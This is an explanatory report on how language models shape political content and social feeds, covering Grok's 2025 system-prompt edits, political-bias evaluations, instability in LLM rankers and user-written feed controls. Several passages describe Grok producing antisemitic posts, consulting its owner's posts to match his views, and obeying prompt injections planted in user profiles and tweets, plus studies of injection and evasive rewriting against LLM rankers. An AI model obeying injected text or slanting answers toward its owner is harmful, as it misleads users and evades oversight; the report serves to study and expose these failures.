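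## Grok's changed instructions and the politics of language models

An operator can shift a language model's political answers within minutes by editing the instructions in its system prompt. This happened several times in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on X. These episodes are not evidence that anyone altered the For You feed, but they matter for feeds because X also uses Grok models to label posts, and an operator can change those models' instructions just as easily.

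### Three changes in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI left the system prompt of its model Grok open for anyone to read. In February 2025, X users spotted a new line in it telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that xAI removed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that the system was working as it should. The open prompt let outsiders catch the change, but xAI had no check that stopped one employee from making it.

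At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers. This time people noticed the strange answers before they knew the prompt had changed. xAI restored the earlier prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). IT-Online reported that the company blamed an "unauthorised modification" that required a specific response on a political topic, and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change.

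The July episode began with deliberate changes by xAI. In June Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that the answer was correct. In early July xAI added public instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. Users soon noticed a shift to the right. Fortune (2025) describes an answer that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

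Late on 7 July a separate update brought back some old instructions. The next day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic comments, some of them unprompted. Users protested, and xAI disabled the bot 16 hours after the update. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes a company statement crediting X's users with helping xAI find the problem quickly.

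xAI then tested the instructions to find out which ones had caused the output. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three lines it blamed. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The other two told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Neither of those mentions politics, but according to xAI they led Grok to go along with whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech. Someone checking the prompt for political bias could easily have passed over them.

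Nobody outside xAI could check, because the lines were missing from the prompts the company had published. The omission misled the programmer Simon Willison, who first guessed that two lines in the public prompt were the cause, then found that xAI blamed text that appeared nowhere in the published history (*13 posts tagged "xai"*, Willison, 2026). xAI had been updating its public copy by hand. In late October 2025, its GitHub page still showed the prompts as last updated on 2 September, although the company had released a new model, Grok 4 Fast, in between. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the prompts had stayed the same or the public copy was out of date.

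The change to Grok's prompt may be only part of the explanation. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a similar edit could push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, xAI's training had left Grok unusually easy to push.

### Trouble without a new instruction

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users found that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. On 15 July xAI announced a new line in the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". If this account is right, a model can lean toward its owner's views even if nobody asked it to.

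Users can also change what Grok says. In August 2026 people put inflammatory text in their X profiles, and Grok repeated it in replies that falsely accused Musk of a crime and called for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok itself attributed the replies to prompt injection, in which a model treats text that it was only supposed to process as an instruction. This is weak evidence, since chatbots often explain their own faults wrongly, but the explanation is plausible. Willison had described the same weakness in February 2025, when a user posted tweets containing a made-up keyword and an instruction. Anyone who then used the keyword in a question to Grok got a haiku praising a software product.

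### How far the answers moved

The New York Times tested how much xAI's edits had changed Grok's politics by asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used. By 11 July 2025, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok did not pick a side under the May prompt but named the left under a July one.

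The edits also moved about a third of the answers to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage from the Times in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Musk presumably didn't want this shift. Editing a system prompt is therefore a fast and easy way to change a model's politics, but an imprecise one.

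Some changes followed Musk's complaints closely. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns (WUSF, 2025). The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This supports The Decoder's conclusion that the slant came from editorial choices, not technical limits. But if the reporters relied on the published prompts, they would have missed any lines xAI had left out, so the public bot may have shifted further than their results suggest, or in other ways.

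### How an edit could reach the feed

Grox, the service that uses Grok models to label posts, can take instructions like these, but Phoenix, which ranks the For You feed, can't. X doesn't appear to have published Grox's prompts.

X reportedly added a reply-bait label in November 2026. If someone edited its definition to include posts that repeat "subjective viewpoints from the media", wording from the July prompt, those posts could lose much of their score while the signal weights and the published code stayed the same. Under X's August weights, a post that a reader has a 5% chance of liking and a 1.2% chance of replying to scores 0.025 for the like and 0.06 for the reply, or 0.085 in total. The label, if active, would cancel the reply points and leave 0.025, a loss of about 70%.

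There is no public evidence that anyone has made such an edit. If someone did, people would probably take much longer to notice than they did with the chatbot. The baseball podcast saw the monologue about South Africa immediately because Grok posted it publicly. If a label were changed, readers would see nothing unusual because they don't know which posts they are missing, and authors would see only that fewer people had read their work. Even an author who could look up the labels on their own posts would have to compare them with those of many other authors to find out whether one side was getting more of them.

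Changing the definitions of the left, right and neutral labels in X's September 2025 code would not change the feed, but it would distort X's record of which way the feed leaned.

### How researchers measure political slant

The simplest test is a questionnaire like the one the Times used. It is easy to repeat, so it suits tracking one model over time, but people rarely ask a chatbot survey questions. The results also go out of date quickly. Researchers at MIT analysed 16 million answers about the 2024 US election and found that the models were "sensitive to steering". Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the traits the models associated with each candidate also shifted over time.

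Researchers can also let models answer freely and ask people how the answers come across. Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that, for 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. This is good evidence of how the answers look to the public, but it doesn't show that they were wrong, because an accurate answer may happen to suit one side.

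A paired-prompt test makes the same request from two opposing political sides and compares the responses. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's would do badly. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics through six models and had its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the results.

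| Model | Even-handedness score | System prompt included |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

The top four are too close to rank. GPT-5 may have scored lower partly because it was tested without a system prompt. Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change the results, and Claude's includes instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic's use of its own model to grade its rivals is another reason for suspicion, although two rivals scored slightly higher than Claude. When GPT-5 graded the same responses, it agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with one another 85% of the time.

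However, two models can agree and both be wrong, and the graders disagreed about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether polite evasion counts as bias depends partly on how bias is defined, and the answer can change a model's score a good deal.

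Grok's 96% does not necessarily contradict the Times' results. xAI had changed the prompt again between the two tests, and the tests measured different things. Anthropic checked whether Grok would help each side equally well, and the Times checked which side Grok took when asked a direct question. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still blame the left for political violence.

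OpenAI's test comes closer to ordinary conversation. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then graded each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
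- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to engage without a good reason.

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

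OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have released newer models since these tests, so the scores are more useful as examples of the method than as a guide to current products.

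### The name on the post

Posts in a feed come with an author's name, and many link to a news outlet. To test whether the source affects a model's judgment, researchers can show the model the same text several times and change only the source. They might credit a paragraph about rising rents to Fox News, then to the New York Times, then to nobody, and ask for a rating each time. Any consistent difference in the ratings comes from the source.

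Such a difference is sometimes reasonable, because an outlet's track record is a fair clue to whether an unfamiliar claim is true. But the track record has no bearing on whether a paragraph is insulting or off topic, so a model that rates the same paragraph as more hostile under one newspaper's name than under another's is making a mistake. A feed that used those ratings would repeat the mistake for everything the first newspaper published.

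Two of Grok's instructions in 2025 concerned sources. The February instruction excluded sources based on what they said about two named people, and the July one told Grok to treat the media as a whole as less credible. Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluations could have missed both. Anthropic's pairs of prompts vary the side a user takes, not the source of a text, and OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation because separate systems select the sources. A model could therefore score well on both evaluations and still penalize one side's newspapers.

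### Why chat answers are a poor guide to ranking

A chatbot's answers to political questions may not show how fairly the same model would label posts. A model that labels posts answers a narrower question, such as whether a post insults anyone, and usually works under a different prompt. It might give answers that match one party's views on taxes and still recognise insults equally well from both sides. A model that declines to give political opinions may still mistake one side's slang for abuse.

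Ranking also changes which errors matter. If a model rates every political post as slightly too hostile, the order among those posts stays the same. A tiny error that affects only one party's posts can matter much more. Suppose a platform demotes posts with a hostility score above 0.70, and the model gives equally rude posts 0.69 if they come from one party and 0.71 if they come from the other. Nobody would notice that difference in a conversation, but the platform would demote all of the second party's posts at that level of rudeness and none of the first's.

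To find out how a model ranks, researchers therefore have to give it posts to label or sort. In the experiment on hostile posts on X, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged a larger share of the political posts in Republicans' feeds than in Democrats', and either the posts or the model could have caused the gap. As with paired prompts, researchers could find out which by rewriting each post so that the parties trade places, keeping the tone the same, and having the model label it again. If the model flags the rewritten posts at the same rate as the originals, the gap came from the posts. The rewriting needs care, though, because some insults make sense only when aimed at one party.

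### Three meanings of neutrality

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't settle whether a feed is neutral, because people mean different things by the word. Some want equal treatment, in which a post has the same chance of appearing whichever side wrote it. Others want equal exposure, in which each side gets the same amount of space. Still others want a feed to favour accuracy, whatever political balance results.

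Suppose a feed has room for 60 of today's 120 political posts. Party A's supporters wrote 80 of the posts, 16 of which contain a false claim. Party B's supporters wrote the other 40, 24 of which contain a false claim.

| Rule | Posts from A | Posts from B | Posts with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment: every post has the same chance | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Equal exposure: half the space for each party | 30 | 30 | 24 |
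| Accuracy: every accurate post has the same chance, and false ones have none | 48 | 12 | 0 |

Each rule breaks at least one of the others. Under equal exposure, a post from B is twice as likely to appear as a post from A, and readers see the most false claims. The accuracy rule removes the false claims but leaves B with a fifth of the feed, which its supporters would surely call censorship. Equal treatment gives A twice as much space as B simply because A's supporters post more. (The numbers are invented, and the parties could just as well trade places.)

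Outsiders can test equal treatment by swapping the parties and checking whether the result changes. But equal treatment rewards whichever side posts more, including one that pays people to post. Equal exposure prevents that and ensures that people see each side, but someone has to decide which sides to include. In Germany, that might mean giving a small party as much exposure as the government. The case for ranking by accuracy is strongest when a post is about the date of an election or the safety of a vaccine. Accuracy is little help with a post that says taxes are unjust, and if a language model decides what is accurate, any bias in its judgment will affect the feed while being presented as accuracy.

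Grok's answers on political violence show the same conflict in a chatbot. The May version treated the two sides alike by declining to choose, but it withheld a correct answer. The answer Musk objected to was accurate but favoured one side. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a July 2025 US order on the AI systems that the government buys requires both "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". On a question like this one, a company may have to choose between them. The same article argues that OpenAI's evaluation aims to keep ChatGPT from validating its users' views rather than to seek truth.

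Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and its guidance for Claude combines two of the three meanings. Claude should be factually accurate on every topic and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This seems a sensible rule for a feed as well, but someone must still decide which questions are settled. On a platform that labels posts with a language model, whoever writes the prompt could make that decision for every user at once with a single sentence.

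## Laboratory tests of language models as rankers

A feed ranked by written criteria is only as reliable as the language model that applies them. Researchers test this reliability by giving a model a fixed set of items, changing something irrelevant, such as the order in which the items appear, and counting how often the ranking changes.

### Three ways to rank 100 posts

| Method | Requests for 100 posts | Typical error |
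|---|---|---|
| Score each post alone | 100 | Ties, and scores that aren't on a common scale |
| Compare posts in pairs | Up to 4,950 | Circular choices |
| Order the whole list | One, with a very long prompt | A result that depends on the input order, or omits posts |

Comparing every pair in a list of 100 items takes 4,950 comparisons (100 × 99 ÷ 2), or twice that if the model sees each pair in both orders. A sorting procedure can finish in fewer than 600 by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, A would also beat C, but this is safe only if the model's choices are consistent. Asking the model to order the whole list at once avoids the problem, but *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) notes that long lists can exceed the amount of text a model accepts, and that models sometimes leave items out.

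Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, had models grade search results 20 at a time, which took 45% less time than grading them one at a time. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the same score to nearly half of all pairs. A feed would have to break such ties using something other than the ranking criteria, probably the order in which the posts arrived.

### Sensitivity to order

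Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, had three small open models rank lists of 25 films or books presented in 20 random orders. Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings averaged 0.58 to 0.70, depending on the model and the list. This means that, on average, 15 to 21% of pairs swapped places between two rankings of the same items.

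Combining three shuffled rankings raised tau to between 0.72 and 0.80. Having the model pick one item at a time, with the rest reshuffled after each pick, raised it to between 0.76 and 0.83 but took 25 passes instead of one. A third method was best at putting items people had chosen near the top, yet its tau was below 0.13, so a platform that tested only for accuracy would miss this instability.

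Input order affects larger models too. Frohmann and colleagues measured which search results passed a cut-off score under different input orders. Of the results GPT-5.4 kept under at least one of two orders, it kept 71% under both. If it kept 100 results under each order, about 83 would be the same.

A much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, started with an overlap of 0.44, and averaging its scores over ten shuffles raised this to 0.71. Training it to give the same scores regardless of order raised the overlap to 0.84 in a single pass. *Ranked by Position* (2026) tested a ranker designed to ignore input order. Moving a film around the list changed its average rank by up to 3.09 places with an ordinary model, but by only 0.06 with this one. Anyone who can train or redesign the model can therefore largely fix order sensitivity.

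In practice, a feed's shortlist isn't in random order. *ResRank* (2026) describes a search ranker that did best when the most likely results came first and lost more than six points, on average, when the order was reversed. If a platform gave a language model a shortlist already sorted by predicted engagement, some of that order could remain in a feed supposedly ranked by other criteria.

### Repeated runs and circular choices

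Models can also change their answers when asked the same question again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the one the model gave most often for that question. The test was deliberately hard, with paired answers of similar quality. It also randomized which answer came first, which may explain some of the changes. Yagubyan cites earlier work in which human evaluators of generated text also disagreed, on about 20% of pairs.

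Most of the instability is in close calls. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a small Qwen model scored 0.38 on a measure of instability for hard pairs and 0.13 for easy ones, and changing the model's randomness setting made almost no difference. When two posts are about equally good, their order hardly matters if both are shown, but it matters a great deal if one falls just below a cut-off and disappears.

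Pairwise choices can also form circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A standard measure of this is the coefficient of consistency:

consistency = 1 − (number of circular triples ÷ largest possible number)

Among 100 posts there are 161,700 sets of three, of which at most 41,650 can be circular. If 5% of the sets (8,085) were circular, the coefficient would be about 0.81. Any single list made from these choices must contradict some of them.

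In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to three small open models that compared homeless households by need and emergency patients by urgency. Llama made the fewest circular choices. Qwen's final rankings were the most stable from run to run, although it was the least consistent within a run on three of the four datasets. Getting the same ranking repeatedly therefore doesn't show that the judgments behind it are consistent with one another.

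The rate of circles stayed roughly constant as the lists grew. If the circles came only from random errors around one true order, they should have become rarer, because most pairs in a long list are far apart and easy to judge. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) likewise found contradictions that chance couldn't explain, and found them in every combination of model and dataset it tested. The models may be applying different standards to different pairs.

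Repeating a judgment reduces its random error. Yagubyan needed 11 votes per pair, on average, for a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. Comparing every pair among 100 posts that many times would take 54,450 requests. Scoring each post several times and averaging the results takes far fewer. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that averaging repeated scores brought models closer to human scores than using a single deterministic score did.

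### What the wording changes

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) reports the tests closest to a social feed. In each of 5,400 trials, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash picked ten posts out of 100 from X, Bluesky or Reddit, using one of six short criteria. The models received only the text of the posts.

The prompt's wording had a large effect on the toxicity of Claude's picks. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged roughly 0.27 when the prompt asked for posts that would get the most engagement and 0.03 when it asked for informative ones, compared with about 0.13 for all the posts in the pool. But all three models favoured polarizing posts under almost every wording, and the tilt was second-strongest when the prompt said only "Rank these posts", without giving a criterion.

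Even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change a model's rankings. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared five versions of the same instructions. The choice of version changed which system ranked first on a test of factual answers, but never changed the ranking on a dialogue test. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama 3.3 ranked 15 countries on various traits. Rewording the question significantly shifted a country's rank in 8.9% of cases, and changing the deployment setting described to the model did so in 35.6%. An auditor who has the ranking criterion but not the rest of the system prompt may therefore be missing the part that affects rankings more.

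### Whose posts the models pick

*Polarization by Default* also reported that left-leaning authors on X were over-represented by about nine percentage points, but this was based on guesses about authors' politics from their profiles and posts. A follow-up by Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had reported their politics in a survey. Authors on the left were over-represented by 3.8 points and those on the right by 2.6, while centrists were under-represented by 4.9. This is better evidence, and it suggests the models favour strong opinions more than they favour one side.

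Although the models saw only text, they also over-represented authors aged 65 and over, by 3.5 points. The models strongly favoured posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of this group's posts and 15.3% of those by 18- to 24-year-olds. Telling the models each author's age, sex, race and politics changed the results little once they also had engagement data, so hiding those details from a ranker would not remove the skew.

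The models favoured established accounts more when they were shown how many likes and reposts each post had received. Without this data, the authors they picked had 57,000 followers on average, compared with 6,300 for those they passed over. Adding the data raised the average for picked authors to about 116,000. A few huge accounts inflate these averages, but the direction is clear. Language models given engagement data can therefore reproduce the popularity bias they might have been brought in to correct.

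### Preference for machine-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models choose products, academic papers and films based on short descriptions. For each item, the models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model.

| Item | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Academic papers | 78% | 61% |
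| Films | 70% | 58% |

Only 13 research assistants supplied the human judgments, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices and found little sign that models favoured their own prose in particular. They chose it only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted, which could be chance. Models seem to share a preference for model-written text, so an author could write in one style for several companies' rankers.

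Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), models reviewing academic papers favoured papers written by models. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no general preference in a search test where a model had only rewritten human documents.

More recent models show related biases. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that all six models it tested gave papers lower scores when the wording was less confident. If the same happened in a feed, people who admitted uncertainty would reach fewer readers. *Same Text, Different Filename* (November 2026) reported that recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored the same text differently depending on its author label. Only part of this bias was consistent across texts, so a platform couldn't remove it all by adjusting scores by a fixed amount for each label.

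### The same mistake for every reader

Suppose twenty human editors each choose posts for a twentieth of a platform's readers, and each wrongly hides 5% of the good posts. If their mistakes are independent, a typical good post still reaches 95% of readers, and almost no good post is hidden from everyone. A single model with the same error rate would hide 5% of good posts from everyone. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing this argument in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than independent, noisier judgments would.

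Random errors do less harm than shared preferences if the model ranks posts separately for each user, because the errors affect different authors each time. But a platform can save money by scoring each post once and reusing the score, in which case a random error affects the post's ranking for every user. Elon Musk said in 2025 that Grok would process more than 100 million posts a day. At that volume, a 1% error rate would affect more than a million posts daily.

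Using several models helps less than it might seem. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for *N* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* is:

effective number of judges = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At a correlation of 0.78, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 models with independent errors.

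Forecasting tests probably exaggerate how much models share errors, since even excellent forecasters all err in the same direction when something unlikely happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can fall almost to zero when independence is defined differently. Still, models from several companies were biased toward polarizing posts and machine-written prose, and averaging those models would not remove these biases.

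### Writing for the ranker

When ranking models share the same preferences, authors can also manipulate rankings more easily. The crudest method is prompt injection. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes how text planted in one item can make a ranking model promote that item over the others.

Optimized writing is harder to classify. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rank sets of ten Amazon products, then rewrote one listing in each set and ranked them again. Simply asking GPT-5 to improve the listing moved it up by 0.56 places on average. Many popular rules of thumb moved listings down, and advertising language moved them down by between 1.2 and 2.3 places.

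As a simple defence, the rankers were instructed to flag and mark down manipulative descriptions. Every listing stuffed with extravagant claims was flagged by at least four of the models. The researchers then used software to search for rewriting instructions that would raise a listing's rank without being flagged. The resulting instructions produced restrained, factual prose, which the models flagged less than 8% of the time and ranked slightly higher than the original descriptions.

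Bagga and colleagues conclude that the rankers rewarded better content rather than manipulation. This is fairly convincing for products, because a reader can check a rewritten listing against the original. Volunteers who did this for 100 rewrites from one optimized prompt rated their faithfulness at 91 out of 100. A political post has no original to check against, and a false claim can be written in a calm, factual tone. The researchers also changed only one seller's text at a time. If everyone optimized their posts, the advantage might disappear and leave a feed of similar prose.

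### From the laboratory to the feed

Search tests have reasonably clear right answers, whereas two people can want opposite things from a feed. Feeds may also require more choices between nearly equal items, where models' rankings are least stable. Even the two studies that used real social media posts left out personalization and repeated use, either of which could weaken or reinforce the models' preferences. Many of the models tested were small or have since been replaced, so the exact error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The results for GPT-5.4 and for the judges tested in November suggest that newer models still have some of these problems.

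Language models can nonetheless match people at labelling, as GPT-4o did with the values in X posts. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with human reviewers of 504 conference papers more closely than the reviewers agreed with one another (0.88 against 0.84), but it also marked down cautious wording. Good average agreement is a reason to use a model, but it can hide a consistent bias against one kind of writing.

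Human spot checks can find such a bias even when every available model shares it. On Community Notes, human raters have kept AI-written notes with basic errors from appearing, though none of these laboratory studies measured how much spot checks would improve a ranker. Smaller biases take more checks to detect. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of one party's harmless posts and 5% of the other's. Checking 400 harmless posts from each party would give about a three-in-four chance of detecting the gap. If the rates were 6% and 5%, a similar chance would take about 8,000 posts from each party. A large platform could check that many, but few outside auditors could.

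## Feeds that users steer with written instructions

A press of a "show less" button is hard for a ranker to interpret. Meta (2022) gave the example of someone who presses it on a cousin's post about a new convertible, and who might want to see less of the cousin or less about cars. Typing a few words would make clear which. Several platforms now accept written requests, which language models turn into changes to the feed. On the largest platforms, a request seems to adjust a feed that is still ranked by predicted engagement. On Bluesky, where anyone can build a feed, a request can shape the whole feed.

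### What people can ask for

| Control | What people can request | How long it lasts | Effect on the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | Topics to see more or less of | No fixed period announced | Adjusts recommendations |
| Facebook's Your Algorithm | Topics and kinds of content, described in sentences | No fixed period announced | Adjusts recommendations |
| Threads' Dear Algo | More or less of something, in a public post | Three days | Adjusts recommendations |
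| Threads' Your Algo | The same, in private | One, three or seven days | Adjusts recommendations |
| Bluesky's Attie | A description of a whole feed | As long as the user keeps the feed | Builds a separate feed |

Instagram drafts a list of topics for each user based on what they do in the app, and the user can then edit it. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that this control began as a test on Reels, Instagram's short videos, in October 2025 and reached the main feed in June 2026. Instagram's models had long grouped similar posts, but only as coordinates that no person could read. According to Instagram, a language model can now give such a group a name, such as "men's fashion". Users can therefore see part of what the system has inferred about them, which is useful even if they never change the list.

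Facebook followed on 13 October 2026 with a chatbot prompt that lets users add and remove interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Facebook may ask follow-up questions and that Meta promises recommendations will adapt within the same session.

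Threads, Meta's rival to X, based its version on a running joke in which users wrote posts addressed to the algorithm. Engadget's *Meta turned Threads algorithm complaints into an official feature* describes how Meta made these posts change what users see. A user writes "Dear Algo" and a request in a public post, and can later review or delete the request in the app's settings. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced the feature for the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Anyone who reposts another person's request applies it to their own feed, so a popular account could give thousands of people the same preference for three days.

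In June, Threads added a private version, described in Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026). That is better for someone who wants to avoid posts about an illness, for example, without announcing it. But outsiders can't read private requests and compare them with what people then see, as they can with public ones.

How much these tools cover is uncertain. *User Control*, Meta's list of its settings, describes Your Algorithm and Dear Algo as ways to enter "interest topics". Users could enter local news as a topic, but they may not be able to filter out outrage, which is a tone that can occur in a post about anything. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, found that the company's next experiments still didn't meet some of users' biggest requests.

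People can also affect their feeds with words they don't mean as instructions. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to help decide what to recommend to them. Someone who asks Meta's assistant about baby names may then see more posts about babies.

TikTok's controls are less flexible. It has topic sliders, launched in 2024, and keyword filters that also catch related words, so filtering out "remodeling" removes "renovation" too. X's main ranker, Phoenix, doesn't take written requests.

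With Attie, the user describes a feed and a coding agent builds it. Jay Graber, Bluesky's co-founder and former chief executive, announced Attie in March 2026 on her blog, The Liquid Frontier. The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) gives an example request for "electronic music and experimental sound from people in my network" and reports that the agent runs on Anthropic's Claude. If the agent produces ordinary code, the language model runs once, to write the rules, and the feed may behave more predictably than one in which a model judges every post.

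Attie began as an invitation-only app separate from Bluesky's own, and heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds* found no firm date for combining the two. Heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026) reported that by October Attie could do more than build feeds, and that Bluesky preferred to advertise it on X rather than to its own users.

### How a request becomes a ranking

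Suppose someone asks for "more local news, less outrage". *Bonsai*, the research tool that builds feeds on Bluesky, handles a request like this in four steps:

1. **Interpretation.** GPT-4o turns the request into a list of things to include and a list of things to limit. Each entry has a strength, from "strongly preferred" to "never show", and the user can edit all of it.
2. **Finding posts.** The model suggests accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds. Software then collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back 96 hours.
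3. **Scoring.** GPT-4o gives each post a score from 0 to 10. Preferred posts get 5 or more, posts the request doesn't cover get 3 or 4, and posts to show less often get 1 or 2. A score of 0 removes the post.
4. **Mixing.** The software combines this relevance score with how recent and how popular the post is, in proportions that the user picks from four presets.

The last step uses a weighted Borda count, a method borrowed from voting. On each measure, a post gets points according to its rank. The software multiplies the points by that measure's weight and adds them up. Here are three invented posts, where a post gets one point for each post it beats:

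| Post | Relevance score | Relevance points | Recency points | Popularity points | Total if relevance counts four times | Total if all count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local paper reports that the library will close | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Resident's furious post about the closure | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cat video | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

The newspaper report ranks first and the furious post last when relevance is weighted heavily. With equal weights, the report drops to last, below the furious post, even though the user asked to see less outrage and the model scored every post sensibly.

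The furious post is a hard case because it is both local news and outrage. If the model gave it a 6 for being local instead of a 2 for being angry, the post would rise to second place under the first set of weights and to first place under the second. It isn't clear from the request which score is right, and the person who wrote it may not have considered the question.

Part of a user's instruction can also be lost earlier, when the software collects posts. One participant in the *Bonsai* study asked for more users from their own area, but the system had no data on where accounts or posts came from. It suggested content anyway, and its designers concluded that it should have been clearer about its limits. Searches might also miss a reporter who covers the town but rarely names it, and careful scoring can't recover posts that the software didn't collect.

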